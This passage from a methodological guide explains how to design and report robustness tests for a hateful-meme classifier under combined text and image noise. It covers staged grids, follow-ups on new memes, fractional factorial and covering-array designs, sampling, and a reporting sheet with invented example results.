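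Wan and Wang also checked how many of these weak spots a smaller test would find. Running each of the 25 pairs of families once, with both at full strength, exposed 59% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 63% for Qwen3-VL. Running every pair at all four strengths, with both families at the same strength each time, takes 100 cells and exposed 78% for both models. About 90% of these failures occurred again in a second run. However, Wan and Wang drew the errors at each strength separately, so a mild version could damage a word that the strongest version left intact. If the stronger levels included all the errors of the milder ones, a test at full strength would probably miss less.

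Stage 2 uses middle strength because it is meant to estimate interactions. At full strength, scores are more likely to reach their floor, and the correct labels are less certain. A tester who mainly wants to find failures should use the strongest level that passed the human check.

**Choosing pairs for stage 3.** The tester writes down the selection rule before stage 2, because it would otherwise be easy to pick whichever pair supports a favorite theory. The rule here selects the three pairs with the most memes that the classifier labels correctly when clean and under each kind of noise alone, but incorrectly under both together.

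Such failures can occur even when the two kinds of noise don't reinforce each other. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) also runs the single-channel tests first and reuses them as controls for the combined ones. Where the models supplied graded scores, only 16.5% of the failures that needed both changes had a combined effect larger than the sum of the two separate effects. In the rest, two small effects added up to a wrong answer. The rule above therefore selects harmful pairs, but a tester who wants to study how a classifier combines text and pictures could instead rank the pairs by the size of their interactions.

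### Why the follow-up needs new memes

Chance tends to inflate the largest measured interaction, just as it does the largest loss in a grid. If none of 24 pairs had a real interaction, and the estimates were independent with standard errors of 1.3 points, the largest would still average about +2.5 points. Retesting that pair at other strengths on the same memes wouldn't correct this, because the calculation would use the same clean score and a classifier tends to make similar mistakes on the same memes at neighbouring strengths. A chance result could therefore look like a consistent pattern. In this example, retesting the pair on new memes would give an average interaction of zero.

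New memes need their own clean and single-channel scores. If the rule selects typing errors with blur, typing errors with resampling, and word loss with blur, the follow-up involves two text and two image families. It needs one clean cell, 12 single-channel cells and 27 combined cells, or 40 in total. Reusing the old memes would have required only 24 additional cells, so the independent check takes 16,000 more decisions.

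Related memes, such as a hateful meme and its benign confounder, have to stay in the same set. Wan and Wang similarly kept all questions about one photograph together when they chose cells on some photographs and tested the choice on others. A tester with only 1,000 memes can split them into two sets of 500, but this makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design leaves out cells in a planned pattern. It is most useful when one meme can have several kinds of noise, like a blurred and recompressed screenshot with a typing error. With typing errors, blur and compression each switched on or off, there are eight combinations. A tester could run half of them, as in this invented example:

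| Typing errors | Blur | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | No | No | 76% |
| No | Yes | No | 77% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70% |

Average accuracy is 75% with compression and 76.5% without it, so compression appears to reduce accuracy by 1.5 points. That is correct if the classifier has a clean accuracy of 81.5% and loses 5.5 points to typing errors, 4.5 to blur and 1.5 to compression. But a classifier with a clean accuracy of 80% would produce the same four scores if it lost 4 points to typing errors, 3 to blur, none to compression, and another 3 to an interaction between typing errors and blur. The design confounds these two explanations, so its results can't distinguish them. Adding the clean cell would settle this case but wouldn't rule out other interactions.

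The more kinds of noise a test covers, the more combinations it can skip. With seven kinds, 8 of the 128 combinations are enough to estimate all seven separate effects, as long as there are no interactions. Sixteen combinations can keep pairwise interactions from distorting the separate effects, but they still can't separate some of those interactions from each other. The method is therefore useful for screening many kinds of noise, but it is poor at measuring how text and image noise interact.

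### Pairwise covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every value of each setting occurs at least once with every value of every other setting. In an example from *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021), four settings with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs. The method relies on most software failures depending on only a few settings. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), studies of real programs found that combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of failures.

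To reduce the number of cells in a meme grid, the tester has to treat family and strength as separate settings. If the text condition and the image condition are the only two settings, covering every pair means running all 216 combined cells. With family and strength separated, the following 24 cells are enough. In each cell, the first number is the text strength and the second is the image strength.

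| | Compression | Resampling | Blur | Sensor noise | Darkening | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Casing and spacing | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Abbreviations | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Word loss | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

This array has as many cells as stage 2 but includes all nine combinations of strengths. For larger arrays, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists software that generates them, such as ACTS and PICT.

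The disadvantage is that the cells aren't comparable. If typing errors do more harm with blur than with compression, the cause may be the blur or the higher strengths. You can use the single-channel scores from stage 1 to calculate an interaction for each cell, but only at the one combination of strengths tested there.

Ordinary programs also usually handle a given combination of settings either correctly or incorrectly, whereas a classifier gets some memes wrong in every cell, so covering a pair once doesn't establish that it is safe. Chandrasekaran and colleagues made 121 altered versions of a driving photograph and found inconsistent steering in 29 of them for one model and 95 for another. With so many failures, the count alone doesn't identify which changes caused them.

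Wan and Wang compared covering arrays with other ways to choose 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the percentage of affected questions each method found.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest combinations first | 65 | 68 |
| Combinations that most often defeated other models | 80 | 80 |

The arrays did better than chance but worse than simply starting with the strongest noise, probably because they use many tests on mild levels. The best method used results from other models on different photographs, which saves runs only if those results already exist. Collecting them for Qwen2.5-VL took about 349,000 runs of the other three models, while testing 300 questions on Qwen2.5-VL itself took about 12,400. A platform that ran a full grid on last year's classifier could use those results to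 choose cells for this year's. The ranking might differ for memes, since Wan and Wang excluded datasets that test reading text in pictures.

**Predicting the missing cells.** *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests each change alone and every pair of changes, then trains a program to predict accuracy under three or more changes at once. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, this requires 91 tests instead of 216. The method would save no tests on a grid with one kind of noise per channel, which has no combinations beyond pairs, but it might help with screenshots that have several kinds of damage. Over 90% of the estimates, including those for cells used in training, were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, but an error of 10 points would hide most of the interactions in a meme grid.

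### Testing fewer memes

The tester can also keep every cell and reduce the number of memes. Saxena and colleagues tested each model in 135 settings, including the clean pictures and a run without pictures, but used only 20% of the questions. For MMBench, this reduced the number of decisions per model from about 587,000 to 117,315. They stratified the sample, drawing from each category of question separately to preserve the balance between categories.

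The next table compares this approach with the first two stages of the plan. The interaction intervals assume, as in an earlier example, that 18% of memes have an interaction of +1 or −1 and that gains and losses roughly cancel.

| Design | Cells | Memes | Decisions | Interval for a score of 75% | Interval for an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 247 | 1,000 | 247,000 | ±2.7 | ±2.6 |
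| Full grid, fewer memes | 247 | 200 | 49,400 | ±6.0 | ±5.9 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 55 | 900 | 49,500 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 |

With about the same budget, the tester can look for large effects across the whole grid or measure smaller ones in fewer cells. Interactions of 2 or 3 points would be indistinguishable from random variation in the 200-meme grid.

Sampling can also leave too few memes about small groups. If 50 of 1,000 memes attack one group, a 20% sample contains about ten of them. The tester could keep all 50 and draw 150 of the other 950, then weight the results to restore the original shares. If the classifier gets 50% of the memes attacking that group right and 78% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 78% = 76.6%. Without weights, it would appear to be 71%.

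### A one-page reporting sheet

Readers can't interpret a grid without knowing its settings. Wan and Wang list theirs, including the value at each strength and the rule for random choices. Their JPEG quality settings, for example, are 70, 40, 20 and 10. The sheet below gives the same details for the staged plan, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Classifier X, version 2.3, tested 2–6 November 2026. Noise in its training data: unknown |
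| Memes | 1,000 for stages 1 and 2, another 1,000 for stage 3. Half of each set is hateful |
| Input set-up | Transcript input. Redrawn captions match the transcript, except under word loss, which changes only the transcript |
| Threshold | 0.41, the lowest that flags at most 5% of 1,000 clean, harmless validation memes |
| Seeds | One draw per meme, from seed 17 and the meme's identifier, with the same random numbers at every strength |
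| Human check | 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes for each family at level 3, except word loss. Largest validity loss: 3 points (−2.2 to 8.2), for hateful memes under blur. With typing errors and blur together: 4 points (−1.5 to 9.5). Limit for the upper end: 10 points |
| Pairs for stage 3 | Most memes wrong only in combination: typing errors with blur (44), typing errors with resampling (41), word loss with blur (38) |
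| Decisions | 95,000, plus a second clean run on each set that matched the first |
| Not tested | Other strengths for 21 pairs, optimised attacks, languages other than English |

The single-channel results stand next to the settings that produced them. Clean accuracy is 80.0%.

| Family | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 5%, 10%, 20% of words | 78.2, 76.0, 71.5 |
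| Casing and spacing | 10%, 25%, 50% of words | 79.6, 79.0, 77.8 |
| Abbreviations | 25%, 50%, 100% of replaceable words | 79.3, 78.5, 77.4 |
| Word loss | 5%, 10%, 20% of words | 77.6, 75.0, 70.2 |
| Compression | JPEG quality 70, 40, 20 | 79.9, 79.5, 78.7 |
| Resampling | Shrunk to 80%, 60%, 40% of width, then enlarged again | 78.9, 77.0, 72.6 |
| Blur | Radius 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% of picture height | 78.7, 76.5, 72.0 |
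| Sensor noise | Standard deviation 5, 10, 20 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 79.4, 78.5, 76.6 |
| Darkening | 85%, 70%, 55% of original brightness | 79.8, 79.5, 79.0 |
| Watermark | Letter height 3%, 6%, 12% of picture height | 79.6, 79.0, 77.9 |

These are the combined cells from stage 2, with both kinds of noise at level 2 (accuracy in percent):

| | Compression | Resampling | Blur | Sensor noise | Darkening | Watermark |
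|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 75.2 | 70.4 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Casing and spacing | 78.6 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Abbreviations | 77.8 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Word loss | 74.4 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

The summary by channel averages the level 2 cells. The intervals come from resampling whole memes.

| Noise | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes left up |
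|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | | 79.5 | 87.0 | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Text only | 77.1 | 2.9 ± 1.2 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 60.2% | 94.0% |
| Image only | 78.3 | 1.7 ± 0.9 | 77.7 | 86.1 | 62.2% | 94.4% |
| Both | 75.2 | 4.8 ± 1.3 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 57.0% | 93.4% |

The last part of the sheet compares the interactions that led to the follow-up with those on the new memes, in accuracy points. An attached file contains the scores for all 40 follow-up cells.

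| Pair | First memes, level 2 | New memes, level 2 | New memes, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors with resampling | +2.6 | +0.7 ± 2.6 | +1.4 ± 3.0 |
| Typing errors with blur | +2.4 | +2.1 ± 2.6 | +4.8 ± 3.0 |
| Word loss with blur | +1.9 | −0.2 ± 2.6 | +0.9 ± 3.0 |

The tester had chosen the three interactions at level 3 as the main comparisons in advance. Only the interaction between typing errors and blur stayed significant after Holm's correction. The largest interaction on the first memes shrank to +0.7 at the same strength on the new ones, so a report based on stage 2 alone would have highlighted the wrong combination.
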